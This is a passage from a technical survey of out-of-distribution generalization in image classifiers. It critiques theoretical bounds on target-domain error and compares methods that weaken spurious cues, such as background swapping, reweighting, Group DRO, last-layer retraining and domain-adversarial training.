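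The final step goes from $\hat{\epsilon}_h$, measured on source images, to the error in the target domain. Wang and colleagues justify this step by uniform convergence, a standard result that the error on a large sample is close to the error in the domain it came from, for all possible classifiers at once. But this sample came from the source domain, and A1 to A3 do not require the target domain to contain the same objects in the same proportions.

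Without such a requirement, the bound can fail. Suppose a network separates mammals from fish without using any misaligned feature, and its only error is classifying dolphins as fish. Dolphins make up 1% of the source photographs and half of the target sketches. The source error is 0.01 and $c$ is 0, but the target error is 0.5, and this gap remains however many training images are used.

Wang and colleagues introduce a fourth assumption, A4, only for a second theorem, and they also use dolphins to explain it. A4 requires every target image to have a counterpart in the training set with the same core features, so a classifier that must recognise sketched dolphins needs dolphins in its training set. Adding A4 to the first theorem would not repair it, because the training photographs in the example do include dolphins, though very few.

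The step from source to target would be valid if the core features had the same distribution in both domains. Whether a classifier follows $f_h$ around an image depends only on that image's core features, so the share of such images would be the same in source and target, and the classifier labels all of them correctly. This condition allows backgrounds, colours and drawing styles to change freely, but requires the mix of breeds, poses or stages of disease to stay the same. It would not hold, for example, if the target images came from a hospital with sicker patients than the one that supplied the training images.

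A more recent bound builds the match in. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, considers target domains that arise from editing source images, for example by replacing the background. An automatic validator accepts or rejects each edit. With the sampling terms left out, the bound is

$$\text{target error} \;\le\; \text{source error} + \max_t \frac{\Gamma_t}{1-\bar{\delta}_t}$$

where $\Gamma_t$ is the share of accepted edits of type $t$ that change the classifier's answer. The correction $\bar{\delta}_t$ is an upper limit on the share of accepted edits that damaged the object itself, which people estimate by checking a sample. Alavi's explicit assumption is that the images with valid, accepted edits have the same distribution as the originals. A validator that tended to reject edits of dolphins would violate it.

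Alavi's bound uses the average effect of an edit instead of the worst. Giving each triangle or circle a random colour changes half of the colour rule's answers and a quarter of the answers from the classifier that requires both cues. These fractions equal the two classifiers' error rates when colour is independent of shape. But because it uses the average, the bound doesn't cover a domain where the colours are reversed.

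### Comparison with the divergence between domains

An older approach measures how different the two domains are. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that, again without its sampling term, is

$$\epsilon_t(\theta) \;\le\; \epsilon_s(\theta) + D + \lambda$$

The divergence $D$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of available classifiers, between how often the two disagree in the source domain and how often they disagree in the target domain. The term $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single available classifier can reach. Under A2, $\lambda$ is zero if $f_h$ is among the available classifiers, because $f_h$ is right everywhere.

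The shape and colour rules agree on every source image. They disagree on half of the images when colour is independent of shape and on all of them when the colours are reversed, so $D$ is 0.5 and 1 in these domains, respectively. $D$ is the same for every classifier, so the divergence bound allows the shape rule an error of 50% in the first domain and 100% in the second, even though its $c$ is 0 and it makes no errors in either.

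For the colour rule, the comparison can go the other way. When colour is independent of shape, $D$ gives its true target error of 0.5, and $c$ gives 1. Wang and colleagues' second theorem relates the two quantities:

$$c(\theta) \le D + q(\theta)$$

Here $q(\theta)$ is the share of target images that the classifier gets right but that a change to the misaligned features could spoil. For the colour rule, the bound is $1 \le 0.5 + 0.5$. If $q$ is zero, $c$ can't exceed $D$. Wang and colleagues consider $q = 0$ likely for an arbitrary target dataset, since $f_m$ is unlikely to hold there as well. But with only two classes, a colour rule still gets about half of the target images right by chance when colour is unrelated to the label. For that rule, $q$ is zero only if colour is misleading in every image. The theorem's proof also uses A4 to equate the shares of source and target images that the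 classifier gets right by following $f_h$. This again requires equal proportions, not just coverage.

The two approaches need different information. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues approximate the divergence by training a classifier to tell unlabelled source examples from unlabelled target examples. The fewer mistakes it makes, the larger the divergence. A developer can't do this in domain generalization, where no target images are available. Computing $c$ requires only source images, but someone has to know which features are misaligned.

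Some extra information of this sort is necessary. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that an algorithm can fail even when both domains share a labelling rule and some available classifier has a low error in both. Without labelled target examples, the algorithm also needs the inputs of the two domains to be similar.

### Checks on synthetic data and handwritten digits

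Wang and colleagues tested whether $c$ predicts target error better than the divergence does. Their synthetic data had two classes. Half of the features determined the label through a nonlinear rule, a quarter were unrelated to it, and the last quarter correlated with it in the training and validation sets but not in the test set. They compared ordinary training with training on data in which they had randomised the last quarter of the features.

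In the second check, the researchers trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using either ordinary or adversarial training. They tested the networks on images altered by five attacks, which are methods of changing an image to make a network misclassify it. The attacks ranged from adding random specks to making changes computed from the network's gradients. The researchers estimated $c$ by running the corresponding attack on the trained network.

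In both checks, source error plus $c$ was often closer to the test error than source error plus divergence was. The researchers say only "often", and they present the comparison in bar charts.

Neither check is a demanding test of the bound. In the synthetic data, the features that determine the label have the same distribution in training and testing, so the doubtful step from source to target could not fail. The attacked digits likewise differ from ordinary ones mainly by small alterations, and the two classes are still zeros and ones. The same kind of attack produced both the digit test images and the estimate of $c$, which amounts to perfect knowledge of the misaligned features. A developer who has to guess how a new domain will differ would probably estimate $c$ less accurately.

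Estimates of $c$ can also be too low. Trying every possible change to an image is impractical, so Wang and colleagues suggest searching until a change makes the classifier wrong, or preparing a fixed set of altered images in advance. The search may miss a damaging change, and the target error may then exceed the estimated bound.

### Why someone must know the misaligned rule

Someone has to supply the $f_m$ in the definition of $c$, because the source data can't identify it, as Wang and colleagues showed with their triangles and circles. This may be a mild requirement in practice, because researchers usually develop a method with a particular cue in mind, such as texture or background.

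Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give a sharper argument with two binary features. In a training set pooled from two environments (the causal literature's word for domains), the first feature matches the label 75% of the time and the second 85%. The first feature may have matched 75% of the time in both environments, while the second matched 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Or the second may have matched 85% of the time in both, while the first matched 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Both cases produce exactly the same pooled data, so a method given only this data must choose the same feature in both and will be wrong in one of them.

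They turned the two histories into image datasets. In Colored MNIST, the shape of the digit is stable and colour is not. In the second dataset, which they call MCOLOR, the roles are reversed. The table gives accuracy on test images where the unstable feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Shape stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
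| Learning from failures | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization, with environments given | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from failures gives more weight to images on which a deliberately biased network does poorly. Environment inference uses an ordinarily trained model to guess which images belong to which environment. Its good result on Colored MNIST depends on a hidden assumption that the first model relies on the misaligned feature. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), which introduced the method, acknowledges that its theoretical result requires knowing the spurious feature or having a model that extracts it. Ordinary training on Colored MNIST happens to produce roughly such a model. When colour is instead the stable feature, the same procedure wrongly discards it.

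Only invariant risk minimization did well on both datasets. This method looks for features that support the same best classifier in every environment, and Lin and colleagues gave it each image's environment label. Environment labels can therefore replace a description of the misaligned feature, but only if the feature varies between the training environments. They would not expose a cue like the signs of sex in retinal photographs, which might be stable everywhere even though people don't use it. Aligning a model with people still requires someone to specify which features people use.

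*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) formalises the requirement that an arbitrary change to a specified part of the input should leave the prediction unchanged, which is close to requiring $c = 0$. Even when we know which part of an image is irrelevant, the guarantees this requirement gives in new domains depend on the causal structure behind the data, and a method that suits one structure may do badly with another.

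### More than one misaligned rule

The bound allows for only one $f_m$. Wang and colleagues accept that there is probably more than one source of misaligned features in practice, and leave the extension to future work. Assumption A2 also requires $f_m$ to agree with $f_h$ on every source image. A rule based only on background doesn't meet this requirement in Waterbirds, where 5% of the training birds are on the wrong background.

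A second cue can make the bound fail completely. Suppose the red triangles are always on the left of the picture and the blue circles on the right. A classifier that uses only position makes no errors in the source domain, and recolouring never changes its predictions, so its $c$ with respect to colour is 0. If the positions are reversed in the target domain, it gets every image wrong. Ordinary training could still produce this classifier, although Assumption A3 excludes it because it follows neither shape nor colour.

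Suppressing the known cue can even create the problem. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing identified shortcuts may lead a model to exploit others that nobody has identified. Alavi analyses the effect in a linear model, where each feature has a salience. If the training data has no exceptions, a feature's salience is the square of its size, which matches the nine-to-one split between features of size 3 and 1 in the earlier worked example. The classifier is right if the features that agree with the label have a greater total salience than those that disagree.

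Let shape have a salience of 1, position 2 and colour 4. Recolouring a training image changes its score from 7 to $1 + 2 - 4 = -1$, so the classifier gets it wrong, and $c$ for colour is 1. In a target domain where only the positions are reversed, the score is $1 + 4 - 2 = 3$ and the classifier is always right. If training on randomly recoloured images removes colour from the sum, $c$ for colour falls to 0, but the score in that target domain becomes $1 - 2 = -1$. The supposed limit on the target error therefore falls from 100% to zero even though the actual error rises from zero to 100%.

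Somebody who knew about the position cue could define $f_m$ to cover both colour and position, and $c$ would then register both. But not every cue needs to be suppressed. In Alavi's model, the classifier is right for every combination of cues once the salience of the core feature exceeds the total salience of the remaining cues. If position had a salience of 0.5 instead of 2, removing colour alone would have been enough.

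## Changing the training data to weaken misaligned features

Training can lower two terms of the bound: the error on the source images and $c(\theta)$, the share of correct answers that a change to the misaligned features could make wrong. To lower them, developers can perturb the misaligned features in the training images so that the features no longer predict the label. Or they can leave the images unchanged and give more weight to those in which a misaligned feature points to the wrong label, such as images of waterbirds on land.

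### Training on the most damaging change

Let $Q(x)$ be the set of images one can make from $x$ by changing its misaligned features, including $x$ itself. The test $r$ from the bound is 1 if the classifier mislabels any image in this set. An image adds to the source error if the classifier gets it wrong, and to $c$ if the classifier gets it right but some change would spoil the answer. In both cases $r$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0, so the two terms add up to the average of $r$:

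$$\hat{\epsilon}_s(\theta) + c(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{z \in Q(x_i)} |\theta(z) - y_i|$$

Wang and colleagues derive the weaker statement that the right-hand side is at least as large as either term, which is enough to justify minimising it. Gradient descent needs a smooth quantity, so they replace the error with a loss $\ell$:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{z \in Q(x_i)} \ell(\theta(z), y_i)$$

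Worst-case training makes altered versions of each image, computes the network's loss on each version using the original label, and takes a gradient step on the one with the highest loss. Adversarial training does the same but permits only tiny changes to the pixels.

In the earlier two-feature example, each image had a core feature $y$ and a misaligned feature $3y$, and the first ordinary step took the weights from zero to $(0.1, 0.3)$. Suppose the procedure can now reverse the misaligned feature. The original image has a margin of 1 and the reversed one a margin of $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, so training uses the reversed image, and the next step takes the weights to about $(0.24, -0.11)$. The misaligned feature's weight is now negative, so the original image has the higher loss, and the following step pushes that weight back up. The core feature's weight grows at every step, while the misaligned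 feature's weight swings around zero.

Randomly reversing the feature in half of the images would also drive its weight towards zero, without a search for damaging changes. The search matters more when such changes are rare, like the most misleading backgrounds in the tests by Xiao and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues tried worst-case training on nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs, using changes to the images' frequency content as the alterations. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose from 90.8% to 92.5% on ordinary photographs, from 24.9% to 28.5% on ImageNet-A, and from 41.1% to 43.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. But AugMix, which blends randomly altered copies of an image and does no search for the worst one, reached 92.9%, 31.5% and 41.4%. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing the most damaging change, since the two methods also alter images in different ways.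 (Wang and colleagues combined worst-case training with a side classifier as well, a type of method that the next section explains.)

### Changes that leave the human label intact

A perturbed image keeps its old label, so the change must not affect what a person would call it. In the notation of the bound, this separability condition is

$$f_h(z) = f_h(x) \quad \text{for every } z \in Q(x)$$

This holds if the two rules use separate features or if the changes stay within a safe range, the two conditions that Wang and colleagues attach to the bound.

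Permitted changes that erase the object probably do more harm in worst-case training than in training with random changes. The erased version will tend to have a high loss, so the worst-case search will select it. The network then has to fit labels that nothing in the picture supports.

### Painting over texture

To make texture useless as a cue, Geirhos and colleagues applied the styles of randomly chosen paintings to the ImageNet training photographs, using the same kind of style transfer as in the cat with elephant skin. The painting is unrelated to the class, so its texture does not predict the label, while most of the object's outline remains. Preparing such a dataset takes a lot of computation, and somebody has to collect the paintings and choose the styles.

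Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, proposed a method that needs less computation. A convolution computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of a small patch around the old one, with the same weights everywhere in the image. A network normally learns these weights during training, but Xu and colleagues draw new random weights each time and train on the resulting image.

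For each image, the procedure picks a filter width $k$ of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels and draws the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/(3k^2)$. Each output value is a weighted sum of $3k^2$ inputs (three colour channels in a $k$ by $k$ patch), so this variance keeps the new pixel values in about the same range as the old ones. A filter with $k = 1$ only remaps colours, while wider filters also scramble patterns smaller than the filter.

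Shapes survive the random convolution because random weighted sums approximately preserve how similar two patches are. Two places on an elephant's flank look alike before the convolution, so they get similar colours after it. The grass beside the elephant gets different colours, so the boundary between elephant and grass remains visible. Anything smaller than the filter may disappear, including shapes that matter.

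Xu and colleagues either mix converted and original images in the training set or blend each converted image with its original. They can also add a consistency penalty. The network classifies three differently converted versions of an image, and the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat{y}_j \,\|\, \bar{y}\big)$$

where $\hat{y}_j$ is the prediction for version $j$ and $\bar{y}$ is the average of the three. It is zero when the predictions are identical.

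The table shows how this affected AlexNet, a small convolutional network from 2012, on PACS. For each column, Xu and colleagues trained the network on three domains and tested it on the fourth. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet.

| Training of AlexNet | Photographs | Art | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 60.1% | 64.1% | 55.3% |
| Random convolutions (blended) | 86.6% | 61.7% | 64.1% | 69.7% |
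| With consistency penalty | 81.8% | 61.1% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Random convolutions in pretraining too | 85.2% | 63.2% | 67.7% | 76.1% |

Nearly all of the gain in the second row is on sketches, which have no colour and little texture. The consistency penalty raised accuracy on sketches a little further but lowered it on photographs by almost five points. Xu and colleagues attribute this drop to the pretrained network's reliance on texture, which helps on photographs because they resemble ImageNet. They also warn that ignoring local texture may hurt a model that has to distinguish similar classes in a single domain.

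Their largest gains were in digit recognition. A network trained on 10,000 MNIST digits averaged 53.5% accuracy on four other digit collections after ordinary training and 72.9% with random convolutions. Much of this gain seems to come from varying colour, because applying one-pixel filters to only a tenth of the training images raised the average to 69.2%. However, Xu and colleagues chose some of the method's settings using accuracy on these same collections, which a developer without target images couldn't do. The PACS results are less open to this objection because the main settings came from the digit experiments.

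On ImageNet-Sketch, AlexNet classified 10.28% of the sketches correctly after ordinary training, 18.09% with random convolutions and 17.62% with stylised training. The stylised network had the advantage of starting from an already trained one, while Xu and colleagues trained the random-convolution network from scratch. Other models have scored much higher. Hermann and colleagues had already reached 30.9% with a ResNet-50 and simpler alterations to the training images, and the five most human-aligned models in Sucholutsky and Griffiths' 2023 comparison averaged 48.1%.

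### Whether shape bias explains the gain

Stylised training raises shape bias and also makes networks more robust to some kinds of image damage. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), Mummadi and colleagues tested whether the shape bias explains the robustness to corruptions such as noise and blur. They concluded that a greater shape bias does not predict greater robustness and is mostly an unrelated by-product. In their view, stylisation helps because it is a strong form of augmentation that forces a network to find robust features, whether these are shapes or something else.

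Mummadi and colleagues left open whether shape bias helps in other domains, such as sketches, which contain little besides shape. The random-convolution networks offer a little evidence. The ordinary network had a shape bias of 25.4% and an ImageNet-Sketch accuracy of 10.3%. Mixing converted and original images raised these to 48.2% and 18.1%. Blending the images raised shape bias further, to 54.9%, but raised accuracy only to 16.9%. Two networks can't settle the question, but a developer who chose between these augmentations by shape bias would have picked the one that was less accurate on sketches.

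### Giving objects new backgrounds

The background is easier to change than the texture without affecting the object, provided one can tell where the object ends. Marking the outline by hand in every training image is expensive. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, automated most of the work with a method called AutoBackSwap:

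1. People divide a few hundred images into a grid, 16 by 16 in the main Waterbirds experiment, and mark which squares contain the object. For Waterbirds, 287 images were enough.
2. A detector network learns from these marks and separates object from background in the whole training set.
3. An image-generating network fills the hole that each object leaves in its background.
4. During training, the procedure resizes, shifts and rotates an object, pastes it onto a randomly drawn background, and keeps the object's label.

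The method draws backgrounds without needing labels for water or land. It picks a class at random, then takes the background of a random image from that class. In Waterbirds, about 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds are on water, so the chance of drawing water is $0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.5$ for both kinds of bird, and the background no longer predicts the label. Drawing evenly from all the backgrounds would also break this link, though it would draw water less often. Worst-group accuracy with even drawing differed by less than a point from accuracy when drawing by the true type of background.

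Errors in the masks show what happens when the separability condition fails in practice. When the marks included only squares that lay completely inside the bird, the detector classed the bird's edges as background, the swap cut them off, and worst-group accuracy fell sharply. When the marks included every square with even one pixel of bird, the swap kept some of the old background around the bird, but accuracy fell only slightly. It therefore seems safer to leave some of the misaligned feature in place than to damage the core feature. The way the hole is filled matters less, since painting it the average colour of the image lowered accuracy by only about two points.

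When Roder and Schweighofer removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the Waterbirds training set, AutoBackSwap still reached a worst-group accuracy of about 92%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training. But Waterbirds is a favorable test for the method, because its test images are also pasted composites and may share the cut-and-paste traces in AutoBackSwap's training images.

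Spawrious is a better check, because a text-to-image model generated its pictures of dogs as whole scenes. Its six settings use either one or two backgrounds per breed. In the hardest, "many-to-many hard", the method raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 64.3%. In "one-to-one easy", it made no real difference (88.9%, against 89.1% for ordinary training). On a synthetic set of vehicles that Roder and Schweighofer made, it raised worst-group accuracy from 9.5% to 87.2%. They acknowledge that a pasted object may land somewhere implausible, such as a car floating above a road, because the method does not account for how objects fit into scenes.

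### Giving more weight to the exceptions

Waterbirds already contains a few pictures in which the background disagrees with the bird. Training could therefore use these more often instead of making new ones. Let $p$ be the distribution of the training images and $q$ one in which the background is unrelated to the label. If each image gets the weight

$$\lambda(x) = \frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}$$

the weighted average loss on the training images estimates the average loss under $q$.

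The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. For all four groups to count equally, each waterbird on land needs a weight of $4795/(4 \times 56) \approx 21.4$ and each landbird on land a weight of 0.34. If the training set had no waterbirds on land, reweighting could not supply them, so Wang and colleagues have to assume that $q$ is zero wherever $p$ is zero. Reweighting can therefore prepare a model only for combinations that occur in training.

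Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), the method that Sagawa and colleagues introduced with Waterbirds, adjusts the weights during training. It minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. Jumping from one worst group to another would make training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight $w_g$ for each group and updates it gradually:

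$$w_g \leftarrow \frac{w_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h w_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

Suppose four groups each start with a weight of 0.25. Three have a loss of 0.1 and the fourth has a loss of 2.0. With a step size $\eta$ of 1, one update raises the fourth group's weight to 0.69 and lowers the others to 0.10 each. In practice $\eta$ is much smaller, so the weights shift over many steps.

Wang and colleagues print a different formula for Group DRO, in which an image's weight is $e^{\ell}$ for that image divided by the sum of $e^{\ell}$ over its group. The weights in each group then add up to 1, so hard images gain weight only within their group, and every group counts equally however badly the model does on it. Training would therefore not focus on the worst group.

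Any kind of reweighting also becomes less effective when a network is large enough to fit every training image, because all the losses are then close to zero and there is little left to reweight. For linear classifiers, long training approaches the max-margin classifier whatever the weights. Giving an image a weight of 20 has the same effect on the total loss as including it 20 times, and duplicates don't change the maximum margin. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO needed stronger regularization than usual, such as early stopping or a larger penalty on the network's weights, to substantially improve networks that can fit all their training images.

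Group DRO also requires a group label for every training image, so someone must first recognise the cue and then record it for each image, in this case by labelling the background as land or water.

### Finding the exceptions without group labels

Two methods from 2020 and 2021 try to find images where the shortcut fails by looking at a network's mistakes. *Learning from Failure* (Nam et al., 2020) trains two networks side by side. The first learns to rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible, and the second, which developers will use, concentrates on the images that the first gets wrong.

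To make the first network biased, they multiply the usual gradient for each image by $p^{0.7}$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct label. An image with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its gradient and an image with $p = 0.1$ only 20%. The network thus keeps reinforcing whatever it learned first, which is often the shortcut. If $\phi$ is the biased network and $\theta$ the main one, the main network's weight for an image is

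$$\lambda(x) = \frac{\ell(\phi(x), y)}{\ell(\phi(x), y) + \ell(\theta(x), y)}$$

For a waterbird on land, the biased network might have a loss of 2.0 and the main network 0.5, which gives a weight of $2.0/2.5 = 0.8$. For a waterbird on water, losses of 0.1 and 0.5 give a weight of $0.1/0.6$, or about 0.17. The exception, the waterbird on land, therefore counts almost five times as much.

The method fails if the two networks learn the same thing, because their losses are then equal and every image gets a weight of 0.5. It also can't separate exceptions from labelling errors. If the biased network has a loss of 3.0 on a mislabelled picture and the main network has memorised the wrong label with a loss of 0.1, the picture gets a weight of 0.97. The method assumes that the feature learned first is the misaligned one. When Lin and colleagues made colour the stable feature, the method did worse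 than ordinary training.

Just Train Twice (2021) trains two networks in sequence. A developer trains the first in the ordinary way, then gives the training images it misclassifies more weight when training the second. Training of the first network has to stop early, while it still makes mistakes. The fully trained Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues studied labelled every training image correctly, so it would have left no images to give more weight. Just Train Twice still needed group labels for a small validation set to choose settings such as the stopping point and the extra weight. Without these labels, a developer could not directly see which settings help the worst group.

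### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features from the layers below it into a score for each class. If those features already describe the bird well, retraining this one layer may be enough. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed this in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2023). Their method trains the whole network in the ordinary way, then freezes the earlier layers and trains a new last layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of images from each group.

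Suppose a network has one feature for the bird and one for the background, each equal to $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, and the last layer gives them weights of 1 and 2. A waterbird on land gets a score of $1 - 2 = -1$, so the network classifies it as a landbird. In the balanced dataset, the background matches the bird type only half the time, so retraining moves the background weight towards zero and the prediction comes to depend on the bird feature.

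In Roder and Schweighofer's tests, a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%, and retraining only its last layer on balanced data raised this to 90.7%. The earlier layers must therefore have already contained enough information about the birds to classify them correctly, and the original last layer had given it too little weight. Kirichenko and her co-authors conclude more generally that networks often learn the core features during ordinary training even when their predictions rely on the background.

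The Waterbirds result alone doesn't show that the network learned these features from the biased data. The ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, and its bird features may have come from that pretraining. But Hermann and colleagues found something similar without a separate pretraining stage: AlexNet's hidden layers held enough information to identify an object's shape, although the network classified mostly by texture. This doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues' finding that networks' predictions did not depend on complex features, because a hidden layer may encode a feature that doesn't affect the predictions.

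The balanced dataset requires group labels, though far fewer than Group DRO does. A variant called automatic feature reweighting avoids using group labels by retraining the last layer with more weight on images for which the original network has a high loss. It reached only 78.6% in the same tests, so using group labels added about 12 points.

### When the exceptions are missing

Roder and Schweighofer compared these methods on Waterbirds with and without the 240 training images that break the pattern. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test images. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg's 2021 method also creates images with new backgrounds, but it requires an exact outline of every object. In addition, it trains the network to be less confident in the label when the object is missing.

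| Method | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Strong general augmentation | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last layer, balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Last layer, weighted by loss | 78.6% | 22.2% |
| Chang and co-authors | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | over 92.7% | about 92% |

Every reweighting method did worse than ordinary training, and retraining the last layer lowered accuracy by 18 points. When the training data contains only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, no reweighting can separate the bird from its background. The methods that swap backgrounds kept most of their accuracy because they create the missing combinations, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

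General augmentation (blending pairs of images, pasting rectangles from one image into another and distorting colours) did not help either. None of these changes specifically targets the background, and Roder and Schweighofer suspect that the changes made the network rely on it more, although they did not test this.

The first column may understate what Group DRO can do. To avoid using information about the background, Roder and Schweighofer used average validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, which is not what Group DRO optimizes. This choice matters little for the second column, since the necessary images are absent.

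Roder and Schweighofer also tested large pretrained models without training them on the datasets. On Waterbirds, CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of only 31.5%. Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a model that processes images and text, reached 70.6% when told to ignore the background but did much worse without that instruction. On the many-to-many hard setting of Spawrious, CLIP reached 79.9%, compared with 64.3% for AutoBackSwap. Roder and Schweighofer think this is because dogs are common in such models' pretraining data and because the Spawrious pictures have no natural link as strong as the one between waterbirds and water. A large pretrained model can therefore be more robust on familiar objects than a smaller model trained on carefully altered data.

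### Selecting a subset of the images

Developers sometimes save computation by training on a coreset, a subset of the dataset selected by scoring each image's difficulty or importance. This is an extreme form of reweighting, in which every weight is 0 or 1, and it can remove or concentrate the exceptions to a spurious correlation. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five scores and several selection rules on ten datasets, eight of which contain images.

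They measured how biased a subset is by its bias level:

$$\max_{y,a} \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}$$

where $y$ is a class and $a$ a value of the cue, such as a water background. The value is 1 if the cue is unrelated to the class. In a subset of Waterbirds with equal numbers of both birds, water appears behind about 95% of waterbirds and half of all birds, so the bias level is $0.95/0.5 = 1.9$.

One of the scores is the distance between a trained network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. If a network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9, the score is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.14$. At a probability of 0.1, the score is about 1.27. Images that contradict the shortcut tend to have high scores, so keeping the highest-scoring images usually lowered the bias level, and keeping the lowest-scoring ones raised it. Other scores measure how unusual an image is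 in a pretrained network's representation. In the more realistic datasets, these scores were little help in identifying images that contradict the shortcut, so selecting by them was less likely to change the bias level.

The table shows worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of the images in four of the datasets. "Hardest" and "easiest" refer to the score above. Only the balanced selection uses group labels.

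| Dataset | Random | Balanced groups | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| MetaShift | 73.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| UrbanCars (several cues) | 16.8% | 50.4% | 23.2% | 7.2% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

Choosing the hardest images, without using group labels, recovered about two thirds of the benefit of those labels on Waterbirds, but less than a fifth on UrbanCars, where several cues mislead the network at once. On CelebA, a collection of portraits, the easiest images gave the best result and the hardest gave the worst. A developer who doesn't know the misleading cue therefore can't assume that hard images are the useful exceptions to it.

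A lower bias level didn't always mean a more robust model. Among very small subsets, those made up of the hardest images had the lowest bias level but often gave poor worst-group accuracy. To find out why, Dharmasiri and colleagues kept the bias level constant by fixing the number of images from each group, and varied only which images they took. On Waterbirds and a version of UrbanCars, taking the hardest images within each group gave results similar to or worse than taking random ones.

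Some of the hardest images have wrong labels, and others are so unusual that a network learns little about the class from them. Leaving out the hardest 3% before selecting a subset improved worst-group accuracy for subsets of 2% and 5% of Waterbirds, even though it raised the bias level. Waterbirds contains three mislabelled species, and mislabelled images can also harm Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice, because both give more weight to images that a network finds hard.

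## Penalising misaligned features inside the network

A developer can also leave the images and their weights alone and change what the network keeps from each image. Methods of this kind divide the network into an encoder $E$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier $C$, which turns those numbers into a label. Many of them add a side classifier $S$, which reads the same numbers and tries to make a prediction from the features that the encoder should discard. The encoder and the main classifier minimise

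$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\ell\big(C(E(x_i)), y_i\big) - \lambda\, \ell\big(S(E(x_i)), t_i\big)\Big]$$

where $t_i$ is the correct answer for the side classifier and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the minus sign, the encoder gains when the side classifier fails. The side classifier meanwhile trains to reduce its own loss, so it keeps searching for whatever the encoder has left in.

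If the side classifier could use the whole encoding to predict the label, the two terms would work directly against each other, since any encoding that reveals the label to $C$ also reveals it to $S$. Wang, Huang and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. A developer who knows the misaligned features can design a side classifier that picks up little else, or the side classifier can predict something other than the label, such as the domain an image comes from.

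### Gradient reversal

In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) trained a network called DANN to suppress features that reveal an image's domain. DANN is a domain adaptation method because it trains on unlabelled target images as well as labelled source images. The main classifier learns from the source images, while a side classifier learns to tell the two domains apart. The encoder learns to help the main classifier and hinder the side classifier.

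Ordinary gradient descent on both losses would do the opposite and make the domains easier to tell apart. Ganin and Victor Lempitsky had already solved this in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) with a gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the domain classifier. It passes the encoding forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient coming back by $-\lambda$. With a learning rate $\eta$, label loss $L_y$ and domain loss $L_d$, the encoder's parameters change as follows:

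$$\theta_E \leftarrow \theta_E - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_E} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_E}\right)$$

Suppose one parameter controls how strongly the encoding responds to blue water. The gradient of the label loss is −0.3 and that of the domain loss is −0.5, so a larger value would help both classifiers. At a learning rate of 0.1, training on the labels alone would raise the parameter by 0.03. With $\lambda = 1$, the combined gradient is $-0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2$, and the parameter falls by 0.02. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the combined gradient is −0.05, and the parameter still rises by 0.005. A weak penalty may slow the network's learning of a useful shortcut without stopping it.

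The idea comes from the divergence bound of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues. If the best available domain classifier has an error of $\varepsilon$, the estimated divergence is $2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$. An error of 10% gives 1.6, and guessing, which has an error of 50%, gives 0. DANN pushes the encoding towards the point where the domain classifier can only guess.

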